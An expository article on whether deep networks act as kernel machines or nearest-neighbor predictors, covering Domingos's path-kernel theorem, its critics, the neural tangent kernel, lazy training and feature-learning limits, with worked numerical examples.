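# Kernel and nearest-neighbor interpretations of what deep networks learn

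## Predicting from examples and predicting from rules

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training sets these parameters so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples with known answers. Researchers disagree about how to describe the result. Kernel and nearest-neighbor interpretations treat the trained network as a machine that compares each new input with its training examples and blends their answers. The rival account is that the network has extracted the features or rules behind the answers, and that resemblance to particular examples matters little after training. A network that blends stored answers should be reliable on inputs close to its training data and poor on inputs far from it, while one that has learned a rule should work wherever the rule holds.

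Both accounts lean on methods much older than deep learning, and most of those methods are simple enough to run by hand.

### Nearest neighbors and kernel smoothers

A nearest-neighbor predictor finds the k stored examples closest to a query and returns their majority label or, if the answers are numbers, their average. Training consists of storing the examples. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to the scholar Alhazen, whose *Book of Optics* used it in the early 11th century to explain how people recognize objects by sight. Fix and Hodges began its mathematical analysis in two unpublished reports in 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, with unlimited data, the method's error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any method could achieve.

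Given the training pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the query 10, a nearest-neighbor predictor with k = 1 predicts 6, because the closest stored input is 3. With k = 3, it averages all three stored outputs and predicts 4. Most people would see that each output is twice its input and answer 20.

A kernel smoother replaces the sharp cut-off at k neighbors with graded weights. It takes an average of all the stored answers yᵢ, in which each counts in proportion to the similarity K(x, xᵢ) between the query x and the stored input xᵢ:

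f(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

A common choice for K is the Gaussian, exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ε²), which falls off quickly once two inputs are more than a few widths ε apart. With a width of 1, all three weights at the query 10 are tiny, but the formula divides by their sum, so only their ratios affect the result. The example at 3 gets about 1,800 times the weight of the example at 2, and the smoother's prediction is 5.999. Changing the width does not help, because an average with positive weights can never exceed the largest stored answer, which is 6.

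### Kernel machines

A kernel machine gives up averaging. It learns a coefficient αᵢ for each training example, and usually a constant b, and predicts

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The coefficients can be negative or large, so the output can fall outside the range of the stored answers. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that in most applications a person chooses K and an optimization procedure then sets the coefficients.

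A kernel K is a similarity score that must equal a dot product in some feature space. This means that some feature map φ turns each input into a list of features, and multiplying the matching entries of φ(x) and φ(x′) and adding the products gives K(x, x′). For inputs with two coordinates, the kernel (x·x′)² corresponds to the features x₁², x₂² and √2·x₁x₂. We can compute this kernel without listing the features, since taking the dot product of the original inputs and squaring it gives the same number. The Gaussian kernel is usable only because of this shortcut, called the kernel trick, since its list of features is infinitely long.

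Sums over training examples turn up in so many places because of the representer theorem, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove in *Mathematics of Data Science*. The theorem applies when the goal is a function that fits the training answers while keeping a penalty on its size small. Any candidate function is the sum of two parts, a combination of kernel functions centered on the training inputs and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder is zero at every training input, so it adds to the penalty without improving the fit. The best function therefore has no remainder and is a kernel machine. With squared error, this method is called kernel ridge regression, and the coefficients have a closed form, α = (G + λmI)⁻¹y, where G holds the kernel values between all pairs of the m training examples, y holds the training answers, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the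 strength of the penalty.

Ordinary linear regression is also a kernel machine, and the way it gets its coefficients is worth following because neural networks train in the same way. Let the model be f(x) = wx, with one parameter w. Define the loss as half the sum of the squared errors on the training pairs. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

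w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.05, the errors on the three pairs are 2, 4 and 6, and the first step raises w to 1.4. The next two steps raise it to 1.82 and 1.946, and further steps bring it closer to 2.

In each step, example i adds η(yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ to w. So w is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, and each input's weight is η times its accumulated error. By the end, the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. With the kernel K(x, x′) = xx′, the prediction at 10 is 10/7 + 40/7 + 90/7 = 20.

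The factor xᵢ in each push is the model's parameter gradient at xᵢ, the rate at which the output for that input changes as the parameter changes. A network with a million parameters has a million such rates for every input. In linear regression, the product of the gradients at two inputs is xx′ whatever the value of w, and Courtois and colleagues show that this makes the kernel-machine form exact. In a deep network, the gradients change as the weights change, which complicates the kernel-machine form.

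Here are the answers to the same query from the same three pairs. The kernel machines all use b = 0 and no penalty.

| Method | Answer at 10 |
|---|---|
| One nearest neighbor | 6 |
| Three nearest neighbors | 4 |
| Gaussian smoother, width 1 | 5.999 |
| Kernel machine, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.0000000001 |
| Kernel machine, K = (xx′)² | 73.5 |
| Kernel machine, K = xx′ | 20 |

The Gaussian kernel machine reproduces all three training answers exactly but predicts a value near zero at 10, because 10 is unlike any stored input and the resulting tiny weights are not normalized. The squared kernel can express only multiples of x², which fit the training pairs loosely and overshoot badly at 10. The kernel xx′ can express only straight lines through the origin, which happens to be the right assumption here. A kernel machine's sum over stored examples can therefore behave like a lookup table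 or like a rule, depending on the kernel.

The data don't settle the matter either, because a curve that rises to 6 and then stays flat passes through the same three points. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) note in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* that data always underdetermine what a learner should do with unseen cases, so its built-in preferences have to determine the rest.

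### The curse of dimensionality

Methods that rely on nearby examples need more data as the number of input dimensions (the numbers that make up each input) grows. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this problem the curse of dimensionality. Bandeira and colleagues calculate that covering the interval from 0 to 1 with points 0.01 apart takes 100 points, while covering a five-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes 10 billion.

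Random samples do no better than grids. According to the survey *Deep learning* (2021), the typical distance from a query to its nearest neighbor among n random examples shrinks only as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, which means twice as many in one dimension, about a thousand times as many in ten, and about 10³⁰ times as many in a hundred. *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model* (2024) notes that the kernel smoother also needs a number of examples exponential in the dimension to get its error below a fixed level, and contrasts this with kernel ridge regression, which fits coefficients instead of averaging.

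A learner that assumes the right kind of rule avoids the problem. If the answer is a fixed weighted sum of 100 input numbers, with no noise, then 100 suitably varied examples determine the weights, and therefore the answer for every input.

A color image of just 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, but recognizing images by similarity is more feasible than these figures suggest, because photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids. A well-chosen similarity measure shrinks the problem further. For example, two pictures of the same dog in bright and dim light are far apart when compared pixel by pixel but close together under a measure that compares outlines. A nearest-neighbor predictor that uses the outline measure may do very well, but much of its success is then due to whatever produced the measure.

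### Memorization, similarity and abstraction

People often use "memorization" to mean several things. Verbatim memorization means returning the stored answer to a training input, or reproducing training text word for word. It alone provides no way to predict the answer for a new input.

Prediction by similarity goes further because it applies stored answers to new cases. When it treats a new case like the stored cases it resembles overall, it is example-based generalization, which psychologists call exemplar-based. Rule-based generalization instead uses the few features that decide the answer, regardless of what else the case resembles. It depends on abstraction, a learned representation that keeps what decides the answer and discards the rest, so that it applies to cases unlike any stored one. For the three training pairs, the abstraction is the number 2, and a learner that has it no longer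 needs the pairs.

The form of a predictor does not reveal whether it generalizes by similarity or by abstraction. A linear regression with the single weight w = 2 can also be written as a weighted sum over three stored examples, and both versions give the same prediction for every input. Testing a predictor on cases where overall resemblance and the deciding feature suggest different answers can distinguish similarity from abstraction.

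Dasgupta and colleagues build such a case from colored shapes with invented names. The learner sees a green diamond labeled "dax", a purple circle labeled "fep" and a purple diamond also labeled "fep", and must then label a green circle. Color accounts for all three labels, but shape does not, since the two diamonds have different names. A learner that uses the color rule therefore answers "dax", as people usually do. For a learner that goes by overall resemblance, the green circle shares its color with the dax and its shape with one of the feps, so resemblance does not favor either label. Both learners label the three training examples correctly, so only their answers for the green circle can distinguish them.

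Neither predicting from examples nor predicting from rules is always better. A rule applied everywhere will mispredict genuine exceptions. These are common in natural data, where many kinds of case are rare.

Language models, the networks that predict text, behave similarly. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes tests in which researchers changed the logic of a familiar brainteaser so that the answer became easy. Models often gave the answer to the original puzzle because the wording was similar, even though the feature that determined the answer had changed. Such failures show that models rely on similarity when a problem is close to a famous example. They don't show how the same model handles a problem that resembles no famous example, and the essay argues that this kind of overfitting can be limited to problems that do.

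Courtois and colleagues studied this difference by training an image network on a task with a known rule, filling in closed outlines. A short procedure solves the task by scanning each row from left to right, counting the border pixels, and filling wherever the count is odd. The network reached almost 100 percent accuracy but failed on shapes too unlike its training set. On one intricate outline, the overlap between its output and the correct filling was only 51 percent of their combined area. If the network had learned the counting procedure, the intricacy would not have mattered.

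They then reduced the task to single rows of 128 cells and designed a small network that could carry out the procedure exactly. With a width setting of 8 or more, ordinary training found the rule. After training on rows with 10 marked cells, the network had an error of about one in ten million on rows with 20. A width of 2 could express the rule, but networks narrower than 8 found it only when training began very close to a hand-derived solution. Although these are toy problems, they count against any claim that gradient descent must end in interpolation between examples. They also count against the assumption that a network will find a rule because it can express it.

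### The dispute over deep networks

Pedro Domingos makes the boldest case for the blending view in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). The paper derives a formula that rewrites a network as a sum over its training examples, and concludes that the weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples". On this account, gradient descent selects among features that the network's design already supplies rather than discovering new representations. Domingos thinks this also explains brittleness, the rapid loss of accuracy as a query moves away from the nearest training example. The writer Ted Chiang expressed a looser version of the same idea when he described language models as a "blurry JPEG of the web".

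The opposing view is that networks succeed because they learn which features matter. An article in Communications of the ACM quotes researchers on both sides. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, does not think kernels explain everything about neural networks, but suspects that "maybe the interesting things" about them can be put in kernel form. Boaz Barak of Harvard answers that networks "learn the features from the data" and that any explanation of their success must go beyond kernels. Andrea Montanari of Stanford says it is easy to construct problems that networks can solve and kernel methods can't, and guesses that practical success comes from a mixture of the two. Belkin replies that such results show what networks can compute, which may differ from what real networks do compute.

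The two positions are closer than they sound, because training can itself produce a kernel. In the same article, Barak raises the possibility that a given body of data has a right kernel and that neural networks happen to be a good algorithm for learning it.

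## How a gradient-trained model can be written as a sum over its training examples

Linear regression has a fixed kernel because each training example always pushes the weights in the same direction, but in a deep network that direction changes as the weights change. Domingos accounts for this by adding up the pushes over the whole of training. The derivation takes a few lines of calculus and applies to any model whose output varies smoothly with its weights.

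### Deriving the theorem

Let f(x) be a model with weights w₁, w₂, …. Its loss L is the sum of one term per training example, and ℓ′ᵢ is the rate at which example i's term rises with the model's output on that example. If the term is half the squared error, ℓ′ᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, which is the negative of the current error, yᵢ − f(xᵢ).

As the learning rate η shrinks toward zero, the steps of gradient descent blend into a smooth motion known as gradient flow:

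dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ

Now pick any query x. By the chain rule, its output changes at a rate that adds up the effects of all the moving weights:

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · dwⱼ/dt = −Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · ∂L/∂wⱼ

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training examples, so the chain rule applies again:

∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

Substituting this into the line before it, and summing over the weights first, gives

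df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), with Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t, the dot product of the model's parameter gradients at x and xᵢ. It measures how far a small training step on xᵢ at that time moves the output at x.

Adding up the changes from the start of training to the end gives the trained model, where f₀ is the model before training:

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

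The last step makes this look like a kernel machine. The path kernel P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt is the tangent kernel added up over the whole of training, and it is a proper kernel because a sum of kernels is a kernel. Multiplying and dividing each term by it gives Domingos's theorem:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ) + f₀(x), with aᵢ(x) = −∫ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

For squared error, the coefficient aᵢ(x) is the average error on example i during training, with each moment counted in proportion to the tangent kernel. (It is an average only loosely, since the tangent kernel can be negative.)

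### What Domingos concludes

Because of this theorem, Domingos doubts that deep networks discover new representations. He argues that they rely on predefined features, as other kernel machines do, and that these features are the gradients of a function that someone specified before training. "All that gradient descent does is select features from this space," he writes. If he is right, learning representations is still a largely unsolved problem. He suggests turning to other methods for help, such as programs that invent new logical predicates.

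Domingos also lists several advantages of path kernels over hand-made ones. Engineers can build knowledge of a task into the kernel through the network's design. Inputs that are far apart can still have similar gradients, as the peaks of a sine wave do, and Domingos argues that this helps against the curse of dimensionality. A network's weights hold the training examples added together, so the computation needed for a prediction does not grow with the size of the training set, as it does in an ordinary kernel machine, which has to store its examples and compare each query with them one by one.

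The sum assigns each training example a share of every prediction. Removing an example would alter the path the weights take during training, which would change the other examples' shares, so an example's share is not the amount by which the prediction would change without it. Influence functions are a separate tool for estimating the effect of removal.

### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how the terms of the theorem behave. Let f = a₁²x₁ + a₂²x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates of an input, a₁ and a₂ are the parameters, and both squares start at 0.01. The only training example is the input (1, 0.5) with the answer 1. The loss is half the squared error, and r = 1 − f(1, 0.5) is the current error. The parameter gradients at an input are 2a₁x₁ and 2a₂x₂, so the tangent kernel between inputs x and x′ is

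Kₜ(x, x′) = 4a₁²x₁x₁′ + 4a₂²x₂x₂′

Under gradient flow, each square grows in proportion to its own size:

d(a₁²)/dt = 4r·a₁² and d(a₂²)/dt = 2r·a₂²

The first square always grows at twice the percentage rate of the second. By the time the output reaches 1, the first has grown about 95-fold and the second by the square root of that factor, just under tenfold. The learned weights on the two inputs are therefore about 0.951 and 0.098.

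If the kernel instead stayed at its starting value, 0.04(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′), the training example would add to the two weights in a fixed 2-to-1 ratio, and they would end at about 0.798 and 0.404. Both models fit the training example exactly, but at the query (0, 1) the model with the changing kernel predicts 0.098 and the model with the fixed kernel predicts 0.404.

The moving kernel also depends on the label. Before training, the query (1, 0) is twice as similar to the training example as (0, 1) is. After training, it is about 19.5 times as similar. If the label had been 2, the ratio would have reached about 28. If the label had been 0.015, which the model already outputs before training, the ratio would have stayed at 2.

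To see the coefficients, stop training when the output on the example reaches 0.99. (Without a stopping point, the path kernel would keep growing after the error had vanished, and the coefficients would shrink toward zero.)

| Query | Tangent kernel at start | Tangent kernel at end | Path kernel | Coefficient | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.04 | 3.77 | 4.447 | 0.2095 | 0.01 | 0.941 |
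| (0, 1) | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.287 | 0.3036 | 0.01 | 0.097 |

The single training example has a different coefficient for each query. For (1, 0), the tangent kernel is far larger late in training, so the average gives more weight to the small errors made then. For (0, 1), the kernel grows less, so the large early errors count for more.

Much larger networks show the same dependence on labels. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten categories). They compared the gradients of 100 images from each dataset, ten per class. The similarities between gradients showed no clear relation to class before training, but afterward they were high within each class and close to zero between classes.

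This is feature learning, and it weakens Domingos's claim about representations. The data determine which gradients the network ends up with, even though those gradients come from a function someone fixed in advance. Whether to call this selecting features or discovering them is largely a choice of words.

### Coefficients that depend on the query

In an ordinary kernel machine, the kernel does not depend on the labels, and each example has the same coefficient for every query. These restrictions limit what the machine can predict, and Domingos's formula has neither. Critics can therefore object that the formula is just an identity that holds for any network, whatever it has learned.

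If the coefficients can vary with the query x, the sum can equal any function g wherever P(x, z) is not zero for some training example z. Setting the coefficient of z to (g(x) − f₀(x)) / P(x, z) and all other coefficients to zero makes the sum exactly g(x). We therefore learn nothing about a function from the fact that it can be written in this form.

Domingos acknowledges in the first remark after the proof that the coefficients and f₀ depend on the query. He argues that the coefficients still play much the same role as in a standard kernel machine, because examples to which the loss was more sensitive during training get more weight. He adds that f₀ is the model before training and that the query enters the learned part "only through kernels". Training does fix the coefficients, but the query enters through the whole history of its tangent kernel, which the path kernel does not capture.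 In the two-weight model, the queries (0, 15.5) and (1, 0) have practically the same path kernel value, yet training raises the output by 1.35 for the first and 0.93 for the second.

A second remark avoids the problem by moving ℓ′ᵢ inside the integral that defines the kernel, which makes every coefficient −1. The resulting similarity score is no longer a kernel, because it includes the error on only one of its two inputs and so changes when the inputs are swapped.

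Courtois and colleagues give a better reply. They stop the derivation one step earlier, at the formula for df(x)/dt, and point out that the network's time derivative is exactly a kernel machine, because at any given moment the coefficients −ℓ′ᵢ are the same for every query and Kₜ is a true kernel. A trained network is therefore its starting function plus an integral of kernel machines over training time, each with a slightly different kernel. This result describes training but leaves open what the kernel machines add up to.

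The sum over training examples can compute a rule. In one experiment, Courtois and colleagues trained a network on rows of 64 cells, with exactly two cells marked, to decide whether the central cell lay between the marks. They used 1,024 training examples and plain gradient descent, which the theorem covers. The trained network classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly, so it computed the same function as the rule. With so many of the rows in the training set, this does not reveal how the network worked internally. The formula does not explain the network's success, because it also applies to networks that fail on new cases. The kernel did not explain it either. The rows it scored as most similar shared exactly one marked cell, but beyond that, Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to tell from the scores how the network separated the two classes.

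The theorem does rule out any change in a query's output if the query's gradient is at right angles to every training gradient throughout training. If the two-weight model were trained only on the input (1, 0), its output for (0, 1) would stay at 0.01. Guo and colleagues built a similar case with a network of six units, each active only when the input exceeds a threshold. The target was y = 2x + 1, and the training inputs ran from 0 to 1.98. When they set one threshold at 2, that unit was never active in training and so learned nothing, but it became active for larger test inputs, and the test error stayed higher. This limit applies to any gradient-trained model, including one that learns a rule from the directions its data cover.

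### The experiment on filling shapes

Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several scales, on 10,000 images to fill outlines. It filled some unfamiliar shapes that might confuse a person, but failed on another, intricate one. They take this failure as support for Domingos and conclude that such networks interpolate between known examples.

The failure does not test the theorem, however, because they trained the network with Ranger, an optimizer the theorem does not cover. They also could not check whether the difficult outline had low similarity to the training shapes, because calculating the tangent kernel for these images required too much computation.

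Their experiments on single rows suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the network's design. When they enlarged one of its filters, the design that had learned the exact rule no longer learned it at any width. When they added layers, it learned an approximation instead. Trained on rows with 10 marks, this version had an error of about one in ten thousand on rows with 4 marks and about one in a hundred on rows with 20. The theorem can't be used to predict which of these designs will learn the rule.

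### An exact version for finite steps

The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely small training steps, but real training takes finite steps. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for finite steps, with an error that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) gives a version without this error.

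During one step of gradient descent, the weights move along a straight line in a direction set by the training gradients at the start of the step. The query's gradient changes along this line. Bell and colleagues therefore hold the training gradients at their starting values and average the query's gradient over the line, which gives the exact change in the output. Adding up these changes expresses the network as a collection of kernel machines, one for each step.

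They also object that Domingos's coefficients and starting term depend on the query. They remove this dependence for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the model's outputs are log-probabilities, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct output is −1 at every step, so the coefficients are constant and the collection merges into a single kernel machine. Setting the last layer's weights to zero at the start makes the initial output the same for every input, so the starting term is constant too.

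This answers the objection about the coefficients, but the kernel still depends on the labels. The gradient of a log-probability contains the gap between the predicted and correct probabilities, so the training errors now appear in the kernel instead of the coefficients. To keep the kernel symmetric, Bell and colleagues also have to treat a training input and an identical query as two different points. The kernel is also not unique, because other paths between the same successive weights give different kernels with the same predictions.

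The equivalence held in numerical checks. On an artificial problem with three classes, the kernel machine matched the network to within the computer's rounding error. On MNIST, a close match required evaluating the query's gradient at 200 points along each step. Using a single point per step, as earlier approximations did, gave visibly wrong predictions.

On the artificial problem, the exact kernel's values also did not follow the ordinary distance between inputs. In most directions, they were higher and more stable far from the training data. Domingos's explanation of brittleness requires similarity to fade with distance, which did not happen here. Bell and colleagues conclude that most of what the examples contribute to a prediction reflects an overall change in the network's internal representation. On that reading, the examples matter mainly because together they shaped the representation,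 and much less because any one resembles the query.

### Optimizers used in practice

Most networks learn from mini-batches, which are random subsets of the data, with optimizers that modify the raw gradient. Domingos's proof extends to mini-batches if each example's term counts only in the steps that use it, but he leaves other optimizers as an open problem. Courtois and colleagues found that, on rows with more than two marks, plain gradient descent lost accuracy outside the training set. Switching to Adam, a popular optimizer, fixed this, but they could not derive a formula for Adam.

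Guo and colleagues have since derived formulas for Adam and three other optimizers. They approximate the weights' jagged path as smooth motion plus random noise, then calculate the average output over the random choice of mini-batches.

| Optimizer | How it modifies training | Change in the formula | Remaining error is of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | Uses a random mini-batch at each step | The tangent kernel follows a noisy path | η |
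| Momentum | Keeps moving in the direction of earlier gradients | Each error keeps acting after it occurs, with exponentially fading strength | η |
| RMSprop | Takes smaller steps for parameters with large recent gradients | Those parameters count for less in the dot product | η |
| Adam | Combines momentum with RMSprop's rescaling | Both changes apply | √η |

The formulas describe the average over many training runs, not any single run. The proofs also require the network to be smooth, which excludes the very common networks whose units switch on abruptly at a threshold. The approximation is looser for Adam, since √η is about 0.03 when η is 0.001. With momentum, the formula compares the query's gradient at one time with a training gradient from an earlier time. Swapping the two inputs generally changes the result, so this comparison is not strictly a kernel.

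A follow-up paper by Guo, He and Morel (2026), *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, calculates the largest part of the remaining error for gradient descent, with and without mini-batches, and for momentum, but not for RMSprop or Adam. For plain gradient descent, the correction is

−(η/2) Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ · ∇f(x)ᵀ H ∇f(xᵢ) dt

Here ∇f is the parameter gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The correction is another sum over training examples, but its dot product gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. Mini-batches add a further term that combines the noise in the gradients with the curvature of the model's output at the query. This term grows as batches get smaller. In a test on a simple classification task, predictions varied most across repeated runs with batches of 4 and hardly at all when every step used the full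 training set.

To check the correction, Guo and colleagues trained a small network on 20 points from a wavy curve between −2 and 2. The formula's error shrank in proportion to η with the path-kernel term alone, and in proportion to η² with the correction. The same held at inputs as far out as −3.5 and 3, although the errors were larger. So the formula still describes the network's predictions where the network has to extrapolate, whether or not those predictions are right.

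### Unseen digits, letters and printed numerals

In the talk *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (2026), Morel sums up this work as "training as memory". On this view, a network stores its training errors along the path its weights take during training and retrieves them through the path kernel. Guo and colleagues tested the idea on inputs unlike the training data.

First they trained a network only on the digits 0 to 4 and compared the gradients of all ten digits. The gradients for 0 to 4 formed clear clusters, but those for 5 to 9 did not. In another test, they gave the letters M, N, U, V and A to a network trained on handwritten digits. The similarity between letters and digits was low throughout, with no pattern by class. They take both results as signs that the network mainly memorizes and interpolates. However, a network that had learned good rules for telling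 digits apart might produce the same results, because the first network was never trained to separate a 5 from a 6, and none of the ten digits is a correct label for a letter.

Printed numerals are a fairer test because they have correct answers. In the results from Morel's talk, the network identified 77 of 100 printed digits, compared with about 10 for guessing, although Guo and colleagues call its performance outside its training domain poor. Its most common mistake was reading a printed 6 as a 5, which happened four times out of ten. Accuracy tended to be higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions had more similar gradients. That fits retrieval from memory, but the gradients come from the same trained network as the answers, and a network that had learned what distinguishes a 4 from other digits would also give printed and handwritten 4s similar gradients.

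## Very wide networks and fixed kernels

If a network's gradients kept their starting values throughout training, Domingos's formula would reduce to an ordinary kernel machine, with similarity scores fixed before the network was trained on any labels. This is called the fixed-kernel regime, or lazy training. Very wide networks can train this way, and so can almost any other model if its output is multiplied by a large enough number.

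### The linearized model

Suppose that the gradients at the starting weights w₀ remain accurate throughout training. The output is then its starting value plus a straight-line correction:

f(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (w − w₀)

This linearized model is linear in the weights but usually not in the input x, because ∇f₀(x) can be nonlinear in x. Its gradient with respect to the weights stays ∇f₀(x) throughout training, so its tangent kernel never changes.

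With half the squared error as the loss, gradient flow has an exact solution, which Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, write out. Let X be the training inputs and y their answers. G holds the starting tangent-kernel values between all pairs of training examples, and k(x) holds the values between the query and each example. After training for a time t, the model predicts

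f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) G⁻¹ (I − e^(−Gt)) (y − f₀(X))

The last factor lists the errors before training, and the factor I − e^(−Gt) gives the part of them that training has removed by time t. If G has an inverse, this factor approaches I, and the fully trained model is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) G⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is kernel regression with no ridge penalty, fitted to the network's errors before training instead of the training targets. Anyone who can compute the kernel can compute the predictions without running gradient descent.

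The exponential also determines what the model learns first. Each eigenvector of G is a pattern of errors across the training set, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which that pattern shrinks. By time 5, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 has shrunk by more than 99 percent, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 has shrunk by only about 5 percent. Stopping training early therefore leaves the slow patterns unlearned, which can help if they are mostly noise.

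### Why width freezes the kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that real networks approach this behavior as their layers become infinitely wide. Their theorem covers fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The weights start as independent random numbers, each layer divides its incoming sum by the square root of the width, and each unit's output varies smoothly with its input. The training time stays fixed as wider networks are considered.

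A network with one hidden layer of n units shows why this works:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

The output's gradient with respect to any one uᵢ is of order 1/√n, so training moves uᵢ by about that much. Each move changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, but the changes reinforce each other, so all n units together change the output by about 1. With a million units, each uᵢ shifts by roughly a thousandth. Together these shifts are enough to fit the data, but each is too small to alter how its unit responds to its input, so the gradients stay almost the same.

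In the limit, the random starting weights stop mattering too, and the kernel follows a formula that depends only on the depth, the response function φ and the starting variance. Jacot and colleagues build it up one layer at a time:

Θ_next(x, x′) = Θ(x, x′) · Σ̇(x, x′) + Σ(x, x′)

Σ is the product of the two inputs' signals at the new layer, averaged over random weights, plus a constant for the bias. Σ̇ is the average product of the units' slopes. Neither term in the formula depends on the labels. The first term comes from training the layers below the new layer, and the second comes from training the new layer itself.

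Lee and colleagues tested how quickly finite networks approach the limit. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps and measured the relative change in the tangent kernel. In theory, this change shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows, but in the experiment it shrank at close to 1/n. Linearized training also closely matched ordinary training in some practical designs, including a wide residual network, which has shortcut connections around its layers.

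### The role of output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that lazy training is caused by the scale of the model's output rather than by width itself. For example, the one-weight model f = s(w² − 1) has the tangent kernel 4s²w². Suppose w starts at 1, so the output starts at 0, and the target is 1. If the output scale s is 1, w² has to rise to 2 to reach the target, which doubles the kernel. If s is 100, w² has to rise only to 1.01, and the kernel changes by 1 percent.

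The same argument covers any smooth model whose output starts at zero. Multiplying the output by s reduces the weight change needed to fit the data to about 1/s. Curvature changes the output by about s times the square of that weight change, which is also about 1/s, so the model behaves more like its linearization as s grows. In the two-weight model of the previous section, subtracting the starting output and setting s to 10,000 moves the prediction at (0, 1) from about 0.09 to 0.40, which is the fixed kernel's prediction.

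For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a number that predicts lazy training when it is much smaller than 1:

κ = (distance from the starting output to the target) × (curvature of the model) / (slope of the model)²

For the one-weight model, κ is 0.5 when s = 1 and 0.005 when s = 100.

In practice, other choices often set the scale indirectly. For example, doubling all the weights of a two-layer network without biases quadruples its output scale, so large starting weights can make training lazy. The effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum over units. κ shrinks toward zero as n grows if the factor is 1/√n, but it need not shrink if the factor is 1/n, and an infinitely wide network can then still change its features.

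Chizat and colleagues tested the consequences by training a "student" network of 50 units on 1,000 examples generated by a "teacher" network with three hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs. The student generalized well when its starting weights were small, but its test error rose with larger starting weights until it matched that of the linearized model. In a two-dimensional version, students with small and large starting weights both fitted the data almost perfectly, but only the units whose weights started small aligned with the teacher's units.

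### Scalings that preserve feature learning

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out how the limit of a very wide network depends on the way its settings scale with the width n. They vary a multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of each layer's starting weights and the overall learning rate. These determine an exponent r such that the last hidden layer's signals change by about n^(−r) during training. If r is negative, the signals grow without bound as the width increases. If r is zero, the network learns features, and if r is positive, it becomes a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. Every stable scaling in this family that lets the output change during training falls into exactly one of the last two groups.

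| Scaling | Learning rate | Change in last hidden layer | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Proportional to 1/n | n^(−1/2) | Fixed kernel |
| Neural tangent | Constant | n^(−1/2) | Fixed kernel |
| Mean field (one hidden layer) | Proportional to n | Constant | Feature learning |
| Maximal update | Constant | Constant | Feature learning |

The standard scaling is the default in common software. Its learning rate has to fall as 1/n, because at a higher rate the output of a very wide network would blow up after one step. Yang and Hu's maximal update scaling makes the output layer's initial weights smaller by a further factor of √n, so the other layers can train faster without the output blowing up.

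The fixed-kernel limit can't account for the benefits of pretraining, which rules it out as a model of most modern practice. Training doesn't change the features in this limit, so pretraining on one task provides nothing that a new output layer could reuse on another. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining in this limit is no better than starting from random weights, even if the second round of training updates the whole network. In their experiments with Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text, the vectors for American cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit but were essentially random in the fixed-kernel limit.

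These results assume infinite width and a training time that does not grow with width, so they are compatible with the feature learning that ordinary networks show under standard scaling. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, for which the alternative to feature learning is a nonlinear version of the fixed-kernel regime. Pretraining is still useless in that regime.

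### Fixed kernels on image benchmarks

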